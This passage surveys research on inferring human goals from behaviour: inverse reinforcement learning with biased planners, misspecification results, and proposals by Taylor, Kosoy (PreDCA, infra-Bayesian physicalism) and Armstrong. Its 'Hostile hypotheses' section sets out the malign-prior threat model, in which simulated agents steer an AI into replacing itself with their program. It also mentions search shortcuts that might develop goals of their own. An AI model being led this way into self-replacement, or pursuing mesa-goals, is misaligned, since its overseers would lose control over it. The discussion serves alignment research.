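Jacob and colleagues infer the budget along with the goal. Their planning methods can stop at any point and return the best answer so far, so running one for 20 steps also gives the answers for every smaller budget. They first tested this on simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. The learner correctly predicted 44% of the agents' moves in new positions, compared with 20% for noisy rationality, and it recovered the budgets almost perfectly. Jacob and colleagues took this to suggest that all its remaining errors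 came from wrong estimates of the rewards, even though it had the correct family of planners.

The gains on human data were small. In a game where one player describes a colour and another has to pick it out of three, a model with separate budgets for players of different skill identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for noisy rationality. In chess, it predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for the best alternative and 42.1% for an imitation model that did no search. The inferred budgets were more informative than these scores, because they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's strength and the time allowed per move, all of which the experimenters could check. But the chess experiment didn't test whether the model could infer goals, because it assumed that the players wanted to win.

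### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues asked whether a learner could infer people's biases from the data, so that nobody would have to list them. They used a neural network as the planner, which takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. To match the observed behaviour, one can hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

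If the planner can be any function, the no-free-lunch result applies, so they made two further assumptions. The first was that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This still doesn't exclude the negated pair. The second assumption took one of two forms:

- The learner knows the true rewards for some tasks. It trains the planner on those and then uses it to infer the rewards for the others.
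- The person plans nearly optimally. The learner first trains the network to copy a perfect planner in simulated worlds, then fits rewards to the person's behaviour, and finally adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

The demonstrators were 12 simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids. Six always chose the action they rated highest: a perfect planner, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted agent, one that overestimated the chance that its moves would succeed, and one that underestimated it. The other six were noisy versions of these. The learner saw 8,000 policies from each agent. Shah and colleagues then planned perfectly with the inferred rewards and measured the fraction of the maximum true reward that this earned. The table shows the average result for each group.

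| Method | Without noise | With noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumes noisy rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network, learned without that start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner, assumes near-perfect planning | 96% | 48% | 72% |

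Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one, but Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using an approximate network outweighed the benefit. That is true only for the demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner did much better despite its slightly wrong assumptions. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have done better on the noisy demonstrators. The approximation loss was specific to the networks of that time, and they expected better ones to reduce it.

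The 3% is a different kind of failure, which a better network would not fix. Without the near-optimal start, nothing makes the learner favour the right division into planner and rewards. Yet this method predicted behaviour best. On new maps with the same rewards, it predicted 72% of the perfect planner's actions, compared with 64% for the version with the near-optimal start and 26% for the exact planner, whose inferred rewards had been the most useful. The order was the same for the two hyperbolic discounters, the short-sighted agent and the overconfident one. High accuracy was difficult for any method because many positions had several equally good actions. Still, choosing among these learners by their predictions would have selected the one with useless rewards.

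So both successful methods still contain a prior over planners. In one, the prior is the network's starting point. In the dog version of the cyclist example, that method would begin with a perfect planner and fit rewards to the cyclist's rides. A penalty for meeting dogs makes every one of her turns optimal, so the fit is already perfect when the learner starts to adjust the planner, and no error is left to attribute to a phobia.

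In the other method, the prior enters through the known rewards, because somebody has to say what the cyclist wanted on some of her rides. If they say she only wanted to get home, the network will learn a planner with a phobia of dogs, and the learner will treat later detours as mistakes. If they say she wanted to avoid dogs, the network will learn a planner without the phobia. It would fit her behaviour equally well with either set of labels.

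The prior also includes the assumption that the human plans the same way in every task. Shah and colleagues call this assumption strong, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

### Which wrong planners do little harm

If none of the available planners is exactly right, it matters how wrong a planner can be before the inferred goal becomes useless. Steinhardt and Evans argued in 2017 that predictive accuracy is a poor guide to this, because machine learning is less suited to inferring unobserved variables, such as preferences, than to predicting observed signals.

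Apart from the problems caused by biases, the learner may be wrong about which options a person had or how her surroundings worked. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a study by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, which found that errors about a person's options can be catastrophic. If the learner thinks a locked footpath was open to the cyclist, it will infer that the cyclist dislikes footpaths.

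In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which wrong planners are tolerable. Suppose the learner assumes planner f, but the person uses planner g. Provided that f would lead to an acceptable answer if it were correct, and that the learner never sees behaviour that f makes impossible, the mistake does no harm exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward function R

where t changes a reward function only in ways that don't matter. In other words, the person has to behave just as the assumed planner would behave with an equivalent goal.

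Whether two reward functions count as equivalent depends on how they will be used. A strict standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate proved that this standard allows three changes to a reward function: multiplying all rewards by a positive number, adding a bonus for entering a state and subtracting it on leaving (with an adjustment for discounting), and moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. A looser standard requires only that the two functions have the same best policies.

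The looser standard gives a simple result for noisy rationality. If the learner knows the complete policy and the reward function can be anything, inverting the formula gives

Q(action) = (1/β) × log P(action) + constant

where the constant is the same for every action in a given situation. The action with the highest inferred value is therefore the one the person takes most often. Assuming noisy rationality does no harm to the best policy if the right action is always her most frequent one, and it does harm wherever a bias makes the wrong action more frequent. A cyclist who takes wrong turns at random in fewer than half of cases passes this test, whatever the cause of her lapses. If she turns away from most dogs because of a phobia, she fails it.

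The strict standard catches more errors. Suppose the rider takes the wrong branch at 15% of forks by day and 30% in the dark, when the signs are harder to read, and each wrong turn delays her by a minute. The learner correctly infers which branches are right, but it also infers that delays matter to her about half as much in the dark as by day. An AI that acted on this would add a minute to a night ride to save her 40 seconds by day.

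Researchers disagree about how sensitive the inferred reward is to small errors in the human model. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that an adversary can construct small biases that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They considered it more important that, under certain assumptions, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, and they supported this result with experiments on simulated and human data. If those assumptions hold, improving the human model would also improve the inferred reward.

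Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reject those assumptions. One of them, that a single reward function fits the data best, is false in most real cases. Hong and Bhatia did not establish whether another, a technical condition called strong log-concavity, usually holds. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the ordinary numerical distance between reward functions. Two reward functions can be far apart on that measure and still rank all policies identically, as R and 100R do. A tiny reward function and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. Using their own measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when the rankings agree, Skalse and Abate concluded that very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

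For example, if a rider goes left at a fork 51% of the time, a learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that she prefers left. If a small unmodelled habit changes the figure to 49%, the learner infers the opposite, and the error on Skalse and Abate's scale is 1. Their definition of robustness describes the worst case because it covers every possible reward function, including those of people who are nearly indifferent. If the rider went left 95% of the time, a shift of two percentage points would not reverse the inference.

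A bias can even help reward inference if the learner models it correctly. *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021) gives an example with two rewards and a dangerous hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward she prefers, so the learner cannot infer her preference from her behaviour. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more. According to Skalse and Abate, the paper's experiments confirmed that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors, and showed that these errors shrink as the model improves.

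### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has extended the range of planners that a learner can invert. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models agents that notice only part of their surroundings. For comparison, the researchers gave a conventional learner, which assumes unlimited attention, the true rewards for reaching a goal and for avoiding cones and parked cars, and let it add one bonus for crossing patches of ice and another for ice between cones. Such a learner can infer that an agent likes ice when the agent overlooked the ice because it was watching the cones.

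*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the person being observed already knows how to get what she wants, and instead treats her as still improving. It considers people whose average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, and people whose behaviour approaches noisy rationality over time. It proves that some inference methods work in these settings and that no guarantee is possible in others. This approach suits a newcomer who takes fewer wrong turns each week, but it would infer a preference from a phobia that never fades, because it assumes that people eventually choose well.

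The guarantees in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* have a similar limit. The demonstrator can be mistaken about her goal, as long as some reward function close to the true one explains her behaviour in every environment. Under that assumption, the inferred reward works in new environments about as well as the demonstrator does. For an AI that is supposed to outperform her, this guarantee is little better than what imitation would provide. The method also needs the demonstrator's random errors to identify the reward, so it excludes people who never choose at random.

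*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) simplifies the calculation for noisily rational agents, but notes that when people aren't noisily rational, the method still returns a well-defined reward that may not be theirs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) notes that behaviour only partly determines an agent's model of the world, so a learner can be wrong about the cyclist's beliefs as well as her wishes.

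These papers assume more realistic planners and clarify what happens when the assumed planner is wrong, but the researchers still choose which planners to consider. Skalse and Abate expect that no behavioural model will ever be completely accurate, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

### Testing a prior without knowing the goal

Shah and colleagues used simulated demonstrators so that they could compare the learner's answer with the truth. They knew what each simulated agent wanted because they had written its reward function and its planner as separate pieces of code. They could not check the learner's answer this way for a person. As with the test agents proposed for setting the weight on competence, success in simulation supports using the same prior for people only if people are built like the simulations.

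Experimenters can get closer by giving people a goal. The five people in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' test were after a particular gem or word, and the speakers in the colour game had a target colour. Such tests are useful for studying errors of attention and search, but less useful for phobias, because someone moving a figure around a maze has few private reasons to avoid a corridor. Paying the cyclist to ride straight home would not show whether her detour is an error either, because if she still went round the dogs, she might prefer avoiding them to earning the money.

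One can also compare the learner with human judges. Eight people watched ten of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' paths and estimated the goals as each path unfolded. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with those of the limited-search model and 0.51 with those of noisy rationality. This is good evidence that the limited-search model resembles the way people interpret one another. It doesn't show that people interpret one another correctly, and the judges in Evans and colleagues' hardest case were almost evenly divided. Evans and colleagues named finding a standard other than human judgement as a priority.

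Larger simulations would not show whether the cyclist has a phobia of dogs or a dislike of meeting them. Suppose a test contains 100 simulated riders who all behave identically, of whom 90 are programmed with the phobia and ten with the dislike. A learner whose prior favours phobias scores 90%, and one whose prior favours dislikes scores 10%. If the experimenter reverses the numbers, the scores reverse too. The right mix would be the one found among real people, but measuring it would already require a reliable way to tell a phobia from a dislike.

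## Looking for the goal inside the brain or the AI's model of the person

The 100 simulated riders all behave identically, but their programmers could tell a phobia from a dislike by reading the code. Nobody can read a brain that way, though recordings show some of what happens in it between seeing a dog and turning the handlebars. If two planners produce the same behaviour by different computations, evidence about the computation can favour one of them.

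Suppose one cyclist weighs dogs against time. At each fork, she estimates how many minutes each branch will take, adds six if the branch has a dog, and takes the branch with the lower total. A second cyclist chooses the quicker branch, but at the last moment she flinches and turns away if only that branch has a dog and the other would take less than six minutes longer. Except in exact ties, the two cyclists make the same turn at every fork.

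Suppose a scanner identifies which branch a rider favours one second before the turn, with 90% accuracy. When there is a dog to avoid, the weighing rider already favours the detour at that point, while the flinching rider still favours the homeward branch. Each reading can therefore shift the odds between the two explanations by a factor of nine. Four readings that agree shift the odds by a factor of 6,561, which outweighs the ten-bit advantage (a factor of 1,024) that a programming language might give either explanation. No amount of behaviour could outweigh that advantage.

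The scanner helps only if a hypothesis about the planner specifies its steps. The planners in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem are just functions from rewards to policies, and each function can be computed in many ways.

### What the brain's maximisers want

In 2023 the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor gave a working definition of values based on what happens inside the brain. She assumed that the brain contains one or more approximate maximisers of expected utility, which might search through possible plans or learn from experience which actions lead to good results. She took a person's values to be what these maximisers optimise for. Taylor knew that the assumption was questionable, and left it to psychologists and neuroscientists to work out what these structures do.

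The definition classifies some behaviour without using description length. If the cyclist takes Mill Road because her brain replays a stored route, without comparing it to others, then riding along Mill Road is not one of her values. A flinch that overrides her planning isn't one either. But if she compares routes and adds a six-minute penalty for dogs, that penalty is part of the score she plans with, so the definition counts avoiding dogs among her values.

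A phobia of dogs might interrupt a person's plans at the last moment, or it might add dread to the score her brain gives each plan, so that she plans her week around avoiding dogs and hates doing so. In the second case, Taylor's definition counts the phobia as a value. The definition therefore relies on the assumption that a person would want an AI to pursue whatever a maximiser in her brain pursues.

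To apply the definition, neuroscientists would have to show that some circuit predicts the results of possible actions and scores those results before she acts, and that changing the scores redirects her planning. If they raised the score for reaching the lake, she should find an efficient way there, even along unfamiliar roads. A change that only made her turn left more often would suggest a habit or a reflex.

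They would also need to separate the scores from her beliefs. The six-minute penalty could reflect a dislike of dogs, or a 1% chance of a bite that she considers as bad as losing 600 minutes. They could tell these apart from a good enough recording if her brain stores the chance and the badness separately, but not if it stores only the six-minute penalty. Kosoy similarly points out that some joint changes to an ideal agent's beliefs and utility function leave its decisions the same, so a learner may be able to recover only the product of the two.

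Taylor left open whether there is one maximiser or several. If there are several, the learner has to decide how to combine their utility functions as well as identify them. Suppose one system in the cyclist's brain minimises travel time, another minimises encounters with dogs, and the stronger signal determines which way the cyclist turns. An AI that combined the two goals in proportion to their influence would preserve the phobia at its present strength. Choosing any other weights would require a reason beyond the strength of the signals. Kosoy suggests starting with a model of people as single agents, because several agents that cooperate may behave much like one. That model seems less promising when a person is trying to overcome a fear.

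There may also be no maximiser, if people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb. Taylor thought that if people don't really have values, the problem of aligning an AI with them would have to be reformulated. Kosoy replies to this kind of doubt by comparing values to the sun's centre of mass. That centre is not perfectly well defined, because nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun, but astronomers use it successfully. She adds that calling an AI "aligned" already assumes that people have values, at least approximately.

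A single maximiser fits the cyclist's dislike, and several fit a phobia that plans ahead, but no maximiser fits the Mill Road habit. One person could easily have all three, so the best description may depend on the behaviour.

### Extracting a goal in five steps

A sufficiently capable AI will probably have a detailed model of the people around it, which may be easier to inspect than a brain. *Finding Goals in the World Model* proposes to find the person in that model, infer her utility function and have the AI maximise it. The post assumes an AI built like EfficientZero, a game-playing program that learns a model of its surroundings and searches for good actions, but with a much larger model and a better search. The procedure has five steps:

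1. Train a world model to predict observations. The programmers judge it only by its accuracy. It represents each moment by an internal state of its own devising.
2. Run an "Agentometer" on the world model to find the computations in it that are agents.
3. Pick out the operator, who is the person the AI is supposed to serve, and estimate her policy.
4. Run a "Utiliscope", which turns that estimate into probabilities for different utility functions, using the competence score and a simplicity prior.
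5. Give the result to a search procedure, which looks for the actions whose predicted consequences score highest.

The AI can estimate the policy from everything it has learned about psychology, neuroscience, moral philosophy and other people, so its estimate covers far more than the cyclist's 20 turns.

The procedure does not use this knowledge to distinguish a flinch from a dislike. According to the comments, the competence score ignores a computation's structure, so the Utiliscope gives the weighing and flinching riders the same utility function.

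The authors ignored structure because a very advanced AI might represent people in a way that nobody would recognise as an agent, but a computation that achieves goals would still score well. One commenter asked why, if a tool could extract whole agents from a neural network, one couldn't read off their preferences directly. The authors answered that their method should need less understanding of the network. If they could list every computation in it, they could score each one and keep only those with high scores. They didn't know how to make such a list, even in principle, and wondered about trying every subnetwork or every pair of regions among the network's internal activations.

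Even with a complete list, the cyclist might not rank first. Suppose she carries a navigation app that recommends the homeward branch at all 20 forks. For the goal "get home", the app has a competence score of 20 and a description of 5 bits, so its net score is 15. The cyclist's best net score was 11, for getting home without meeting dogs. The post lists chess programs, evolution and thermometers among the things that might look more intelligent than people or have simpler goals. The priors over goals, policies and worlds determine both this ranking and the inferred utility function.

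The third step therefore needs a reliable way to recognise the operator. If programmers train a classifier on examples, they have to decide whether the cyclist's app, her habits or a friend's advice count as part of her. If they include the app, the AI could interpret her three detours as rejected advice, but if they leave it out, the AI attributes every recommendation she follows to her own skill.

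The last step searches for whatever the inferred function scores highest, so any earlier mistake carries through to the AI's actions. The programmers also have to choose how much of the future the function scores. Too short a period would leave out preferences about how events unfold, but scoring the whole future of the universe would be hard to implement. To save time, the search uses learned shortcuts, and the authors worried that these could develop goals of their own.

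The authors built a small version with short lists of possible goals, policies and worlds. By the end of the post, they thought several of these problems were more serious than they had at first. One author now considered the choice of priors a big issue, and another no longer expected this kind of architecture to lead to human-level AI.

### PreDCA and the bridge transform

The five steps are a simplified version of Kosoy's PreDCA, which stands for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. In PreDCA, the AI also looks for agents and infers their goals, but it starts with a mathematical definition of which programs the world is running. The AI then looks for its *precursors*, the agents who could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. The cyclist is a precursor if she switched the AI on, but her navigation app is not.

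Precursors could also include the programmers and the people who made the computer. A classification step has to remove everyone except the intended user. The AI then acts on the goals the user had just before it existed, so it has nothing to gain by changing what she wants afterwards.

Finding her program still requires a prior. Infinitely many programs could have produced the actions the AI knows about, and PreDCA chooses the one with the highest net score. If nobody knows whether the cyclist would take an hour's detour to avoid a dog, this rule selects whichever answer makes her look most like she is efficiently pursuing a simple aim.

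The *bridge transform* identifies which programs the world is running. It takes the AI's beliefs about the physical world, about what every program would output, and about how the two are related, and produces beliefs about which computations physically take place. For example, suppose a program calculates the cyclist's turn at the sixth fork and returns "right". The world is running that program if and only if the world would have to look different had the program returned "left".

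The test works only if the AI can treat a program's output as uncertain. With ordinary probabilities, the transform would imply, more or less, that every program is always running. Kosoy and her co-author Alexander Appel therefore use *infra-Bayesianism*, in which an agent works with a set of probability distributions and chooses the action with the best worst-case result.

The bridge transform is designed to let an AI find itself in the world. An AI usually has hypotheses about its own observations, such as the next image from its camera. To predict that image, it needs the laws of physics and also *bridge rules*, which say where its camera is and how particles and fields become pixels. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* argues that these rules can easily take more bits to describe than the laws of physics. With the bridge transform, the AI can start from a description of the whole world and look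 for the places where its own program is running. The inputs the program receives there are the observations the AI should expect.

For value learning, the transform would supply the list of computations that the five-step procedure lacks. In principle, it could also show whether a cyclist is weighing her options or flinching, since different subprograms would be running. But PreDCA's rule for inferring her goal still scores her policy and does not use that difference.

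### Hostile hypotheses

Bridge rules also make simplicity priors vulnerable to attack. The Solomonoff prior is a simplicity prior over all programs that might produce the AI's observations. Paul Christiano argued that it is "malign", meaning that it might give a lot of weight to hypotheses controlled by agents with goals of their own. Kosoy explained the argument in episode 14 of Daniel Filan's podcast (2022).

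The inhabitants of a universe with simple laws of physics might want to influence ours. They could guess that we will build a powerful AI, simulate what it would observe, and write the results somewhere easy to specify, such as the spins of certain electrons. The AI would then have two explanations of its observations. Either it is on Earth and needs long bridge rules to locate its camera, or it is reading those spins, which takes a much shorter rule. If the second explanation is 100 bits shorter, the prior favours it by about 10^30 to 1.

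The simulators can keep every prediction accurate until a moment of their choosing. They might then make the AI predict that a disaster will happen unless it replaces itself with a program they designed. The prediction is false, but the AI will have replaced itself before it can find that out. The attack can work even if nobody ever builds such a simulation, as long as the AI considers one probable enough and understands the simulators' motives well enough to predict what they would do.

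Value learning seems particularly vulnerable to hostile hypotheses, because many of its predictions are never tested. The Utiliscope uses the world model's estimate of what a person would do in hypothetical situations. A hostile hypothesis could predict all 20 of the cyclist's turns correctly and alter only the predictions for situations that will never arise, so that a goal useful to the simulators best fits her predicted policy.

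If bridge rules take up no more than about a kilobyte, an AI using the Solomonoff prior would learn them after a modest number of wrong predictions. This would rule out hypotheses that make wrong predictions early on, but not one that makes the same predictions as the true hypothesis until the critical moment, because the AI would have no wrong predictions to learn from. The AI could refuse to act whenever any reasonably probable hypothesis disagrees, but *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* notes that a gap of 500 bits would require it to take hypotheses seriously at odds of 2^500 to 1 against.

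A speed prior offers limited protection against hostile hypotheses that simulate a universe, because the true hypothesis also takes a very long time to run if it simulates ours. Even if the hostile hypothesis took a million times as long, Levin's rate would add a penalty of only 20 bits, which is less than the 100 bits it has saved. A strict enough time limit would exclude both hypotheses. The AI would then need a description of the world that takes less computation, and it is unclear from the argument whether hostile hypotheses would still have an advantage among such descriptions.

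Kosoy's preferred reply is physicalism, in which the AI's hypotheses describe the world from outside. Such hypotheses don't need bridge rules, so the simulators lose the advantage of having a shorter one. Kosoy conjectures that two physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar priors and mostly the same evidence, will come to similar beliefs. If the user also reasons this way, the AI should not become convinced that it is in a simulation when the user would reject the idea. Kosoy has not proved the conjecture, and she thinks it is unclear whether people reason this way.

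Kosoy told Filan that the argument sounds absurd, but that she found it more convincing the longer she thought about it. It is most convincing for an ideal learner that considers every possible program. *Finding Goals in the World Model* instead assumes a trained neural network, which would not list universes in order of simplicity. Such a network might simulate hostile agents because this improves its predictions, or because it has stopped trying to predict accurately. The authors thought the first case more likely. They expected good recognition of the operator to make it harmless, as long as the simulated agents did not influence the network's model of itself.

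### Goals in the AI's concepts

The Utiliscope describes goals in terms of the world model's internal states. Those states were chosen for prediction, so they may not match the concepts a person uses when she wants something.

Suppose the AI has no simple concept of a dog. It has found that "moving obstacle near the road" predicts journeys better, and it can describe this concept in 4 bits, while "dog" takes 15. Every moving obstacle on the cyclist's ride was a dog, so avoiding obstacles and avoiding dogs both have a competence score of 20. Subtracting these bits and another 5 for "get home" leaves net scores of 11 for obstacles and 0 for dogs. The AI will therefore favour avoiding obstacles by 2,048 to 1 and route her round horses, joggers and prams. Tests in towns with horses could correct this, but only if the AI can predict how she reacts to horses and the programmers give those towns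 enough weight.

Taylor pointed out that people can be wrong about which concepts describe the world well. Someone who wants to avoid unlucky roads has a wish with no clear counterpart in an accurate world model. Other wishes refer to the person who has them. If Alice wants good food in her stomach, an AI that helps her should try to get food into Alice's stomach, not its own. Taylor thought translating goals from one point of view to another would need something like a theory of relativity for meanings, which nobody has worked out. She also noted that training on human data may bring an AI's concepts closer to ours.

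A programmer could try to write a translation from the AI's physics into the person's concepts. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* objects that this is another bridge rule. Under a hostile hypothesis, the shortest translation could lead to a false picture of the things we care about. The translation would also give too much probability to odd hypotheses that are simple in human terms, such as one in which a physical constant doubles when every paperclip is red.

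The paper's alternative is to attach value to computations instead of physical states. For an AI that wants diamonds, these would be simulations of the physics that defines a diamond. Two agents with very different theories of matter can still refer to the same program, so programs give them a common language. This avoids tying a goal to any one physical theory, but someone still has to find the program that corresponds to what the cyclist means by "dog" or "home".

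The original version also had a restriction, which Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle. An agent could not prefer that fewer computations take place, so it could not simply want an experience of terror not to happen. Kosoy recognised that this conflicts with human preferences, and for some time thought every available solution required accepting a strange philosophical conclusion. She has since reported a solution that seems satisfactory.

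### How Kosoy's proposal has changed

PreDCA became Physicalist Superimitation and then Computational Superimitation (COSI). *Superimitation* means taking someone's policy and pursuing the same goals much more effectively. Kosoy also changed how the AI finds its user. She imagines the AI starting up in a room with one person, who sees everything it outputs and is watched by it through a camera. No other agent would have such a short and direct causal connection with the AI. This should rule out distant precursors, provided that nothing else in the room counts as an agent.

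She identified a difficulty in learning from imperfect people. The learner can presumably recover a utility function exactly only as the person's competence score approaches infinity, and nobody could improve on such a person's decisions. If the person is less competent, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of better planning. She suggests giving the AI more computing power than the person has, so that it could still improve on the decisions of someone who is close to ideal given their own computing power. This suits mistakes that come from too little thought, but it is less clear that it would help with a phobia.

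Even perfect agents are harder to interpret than Kosoy had hoped. She conjectured that if one policy is ideal for two utility functions, those functions must agree locally, apart from scale and a constant. After a reader's question, she saw that this was false as stated. If an agent never takes some action, setting its utility function to zero after that action may leave the ideal policy unchanged. A weaker version of the conjecture may still be true.

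Kosoy still disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that behaviour cannot reveal a utility function without further assumptions, and hopes her competence measure will provide what is missing. She would like a superintelligent AI to be built on COSI or a successor, but only after much more theory and tests on scaled-down models. She would not wait for academic consensus if other projects were about to build an unaligned superintelligent AI and refused to pause.

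### Does structure settle which part is the goal?

The five-step procedure ends with an AI whose own goal is easy to find, because its utility function is separate from its search procedure. If programmers replace the function, the same search will pursue the new goal equally well. They can identify the goal without any view about ethics, because only one part of the program serves as the utility function.

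If brains have a similar part, an experimenter could change it and watch a person pursue something new with her usual skill and lapses. This would provide many examples of one planner working on different goals, which the comparison with physics lacked, and so rule out the indifferent pair. It would also count against the greedy pair, under which the scores would contain a copy of her finished decisions rather than anything about homes or dogs. Cannell's proposal to use models of the brain as priors also depends on anatomy separating the goal from the planner correctly.

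However, the test depends on assumptions about what counts as a goal. Changing the cyclist's belief about where home is would also send her efficiently somewhere new, so the experimenter must first separate goals from beliefs. The experimenter must also interpret the direction of the scores. The weighing rider chooses the branch with the *lowest* total, so a learner that treated this total as her utility would get the negated pair. The assumption that a goal is what the search moves towards is harmless, because nearly everyone would accept it.

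It is harder to justify the assumption that an AI should pursue for her whatever the search moves towards. Kosoy points out that people often change their behaviour when they learn that it is irrational, which suggests that it was never a basic preference. But a phobia can persist long after someone has recognised it as irrational. One commenter on *Finding Goals in the World Model* wanted the AI to model people as they want to be modelled, by feeding their inferred preferences back into the choice of model. The AI might then use its most accurate model to make predictions and a different one to decide what people want. The commenter admitted that any formal version would still contain unspecified parts where the hard problems remain.

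The structure of a computation can therefore rule out explanations that behaviour alone cannot, but we still need a normative assumption. Suppose two women each add six minutes to their routes because of a dog, and the same circuits are responsible in both. One is content with her routes, and the other has booked a therapist to help her stop. A complete map of their brains would also show this difference, in the circuits that led to the booking. But we could not tell from the map alone whether those circuits should take priority over the ones that choose the route.

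## Taking the missing assumptions from what people say

If we asked the woman who has booked a therapist about her detours, she might answer, "I wish I weren't afraid of dogs." Most listeners would then stop thinking she wants the detours. They reach that conclusion partly by assuming that people who say such things usually mean them. Her behaviour alone, which includes her answer, does not justify it.

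Armstrong proposed giving value learners such assumptions explicitly. In *Normative assumptions: regret* (2017), he defined a normative assumption as one that distinguishes between pairs that lead to the same policy. Programmers can build it into the prior or add it as an extra update when the person says something. The two methods are equivalent, but one may be much easier to compute. Since no observation can confirm such an assumption, he treated it as part of the definition of what a person wants. One reader objected that this seems to assume there are no moral facts to discover.

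Armstrong and Mindermann give a reason to expect that usable assumptions exist. The impossibility result applies to people as much as to machines, yet people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation.

### What expressions of regret can settle

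Armstrong's example is a person who has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and who would say "I'm happy" after getting the sword and "I'm unhappy" after getting the phone. The reward function has four unknowns. α is how much more the person wants the sword than the phone, and β is how much they like saying "I'm happy" whatever the gift. γ and δ are the extra reward for saying it after the sword and after the phone. A perfect planner produces these statements if

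β + γ ≥ 0 and β + δ ≤ 0

A planner that gets everything backwards produces the statements if both inequalities are reversed. Neither condition includes α, because the person didn't choose the gift, so the statements alone don't determine which gift they wanted.

If we assume that people express regret truthfully, α must be at least zero, so the person doesn't prefer the phone. But they could still be a backwards planner who wanted the sword, wanted to lie about it, and bungled the lie. To exclude this, Armstrong also lets the person act to get the sword. If they try to get it and then say they are happy with it, a planner that is competent at both tasks explains what they do and say. A planner that is competent at getting swords but backwards at speaking takes longer to describe, so a simplicity prior now counts against it.

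However, expressed regret is only sometimes sincere, depending on whether the person is speaking privately or to the relative who chose the present, and whether they are actually talking about that present. Armstrong admitted that a long list of such conditions makes the simplicity prior much less useful, because the learner again has to separate complicated errors from complicated preferences. He also warned that without other assumptions to balance regret, the result may be an AI that merely minimises it. A commenter imagined someone whose regret carries no information because they regret every choice.

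### Why people call anchoring a bias

In a second post, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, Armstrong looked for the assumptions behind ordinary judgements of irrationality. Nobody is surprised if he prefers cereal to curry at breakfast but the reverse at lunch. People call a change of behaviour irrational when they think its cause shouldn't matter, so a theory of rationality consists largely of assumptions about which factors are irrelevant.

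Armstrong illustrated this with three versions of the anchoring experiment. In the first, a person offers more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number. In the second, the person offers more after a compliment from the seller than after an insult. The third is the same as the second, except that the exchange will be broadcast. He would call the first change a bias and the last perfectly rational, with the second somewhere in between. The seller's words change the offer in all three, but the changes differ in how well they fit the stories people tell about themselves. In those stories, people have a few rich emotions, such as shame or joy, and regard small isolated preferences as quirks or compulsions.

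By this standard, the cyclist's avoidance of dogs is a quirk if it appears only at three forks, but closer to a value if a dog once mauled her brother and she has campaigned ever since for dogs to be kept on leads. Armstrong admitted that the standard is vague and that cultures would apply it differently. A commenter added that somebody could in principle enjoy being anchored and pay for it, so calling anchoring a bias already requires an account of what sort of things people care about.

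### From partial preferences to a utility function

In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda that combined these ideas into a procedure. He explained its two parts in *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview. The AI first identifies the mental models in which people compare things, and then combines the comparisons into one utility function. Armstrong thought the first part was more important, though people tended to argue about the second.

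The basic unit is a *partial preference*, a comparison between two situations that someone makes inside a mental model while holding everything else fixed. *simple and composite partial preferences* gives examples such as "this painting is better than that one" and "that was embarrassing". *partial preferences and models* defines the idea formally. It divides the description of a world into foreground variables y, which the person is thinking about, and background variables z, which they are not. A partial preference for y⁺ over y⁻ then means that

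y⁺ + z is better than y⁻ + z, for every background z

Most real preferences don't meet this requirement. The cyclist would rather not meet a dog at the sixth fork, unless it is her own dog and has been missing for a week. Armstrong later called the definition one of "two failed attempts" and revised it.

To collect partial preferences, the AI asks *one-step hypotheticals*, which are questions about imagined situations, kept brief because a long description can create the preference it is supposed to reveal. The AI also has to work out what the person's mental symbols refer to. Armstrong and Mindermann show why with a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls a confident opponent's bet. She may want his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Someone examining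 her algorithm could tell which explanation was right only if they knew which of its variables stood for cards and which for behaviour. Armstrong suggests finding the internal variables that best predict things in the outside world.

The AI next groups similar partial preferences, extends each group to situations the person has never considered, and weights it by how strongly the person holds it. It gives less weight to preferences about extreme or unfamiliar situations. It disregards preferences that rest on a false belief, so if someone wants to date a person only because they wrongly expect it to make them happy, the AI keeps only the wish for happiness. It then adds up the weighted preferences, which usually produces a compromise between conflicting ones.

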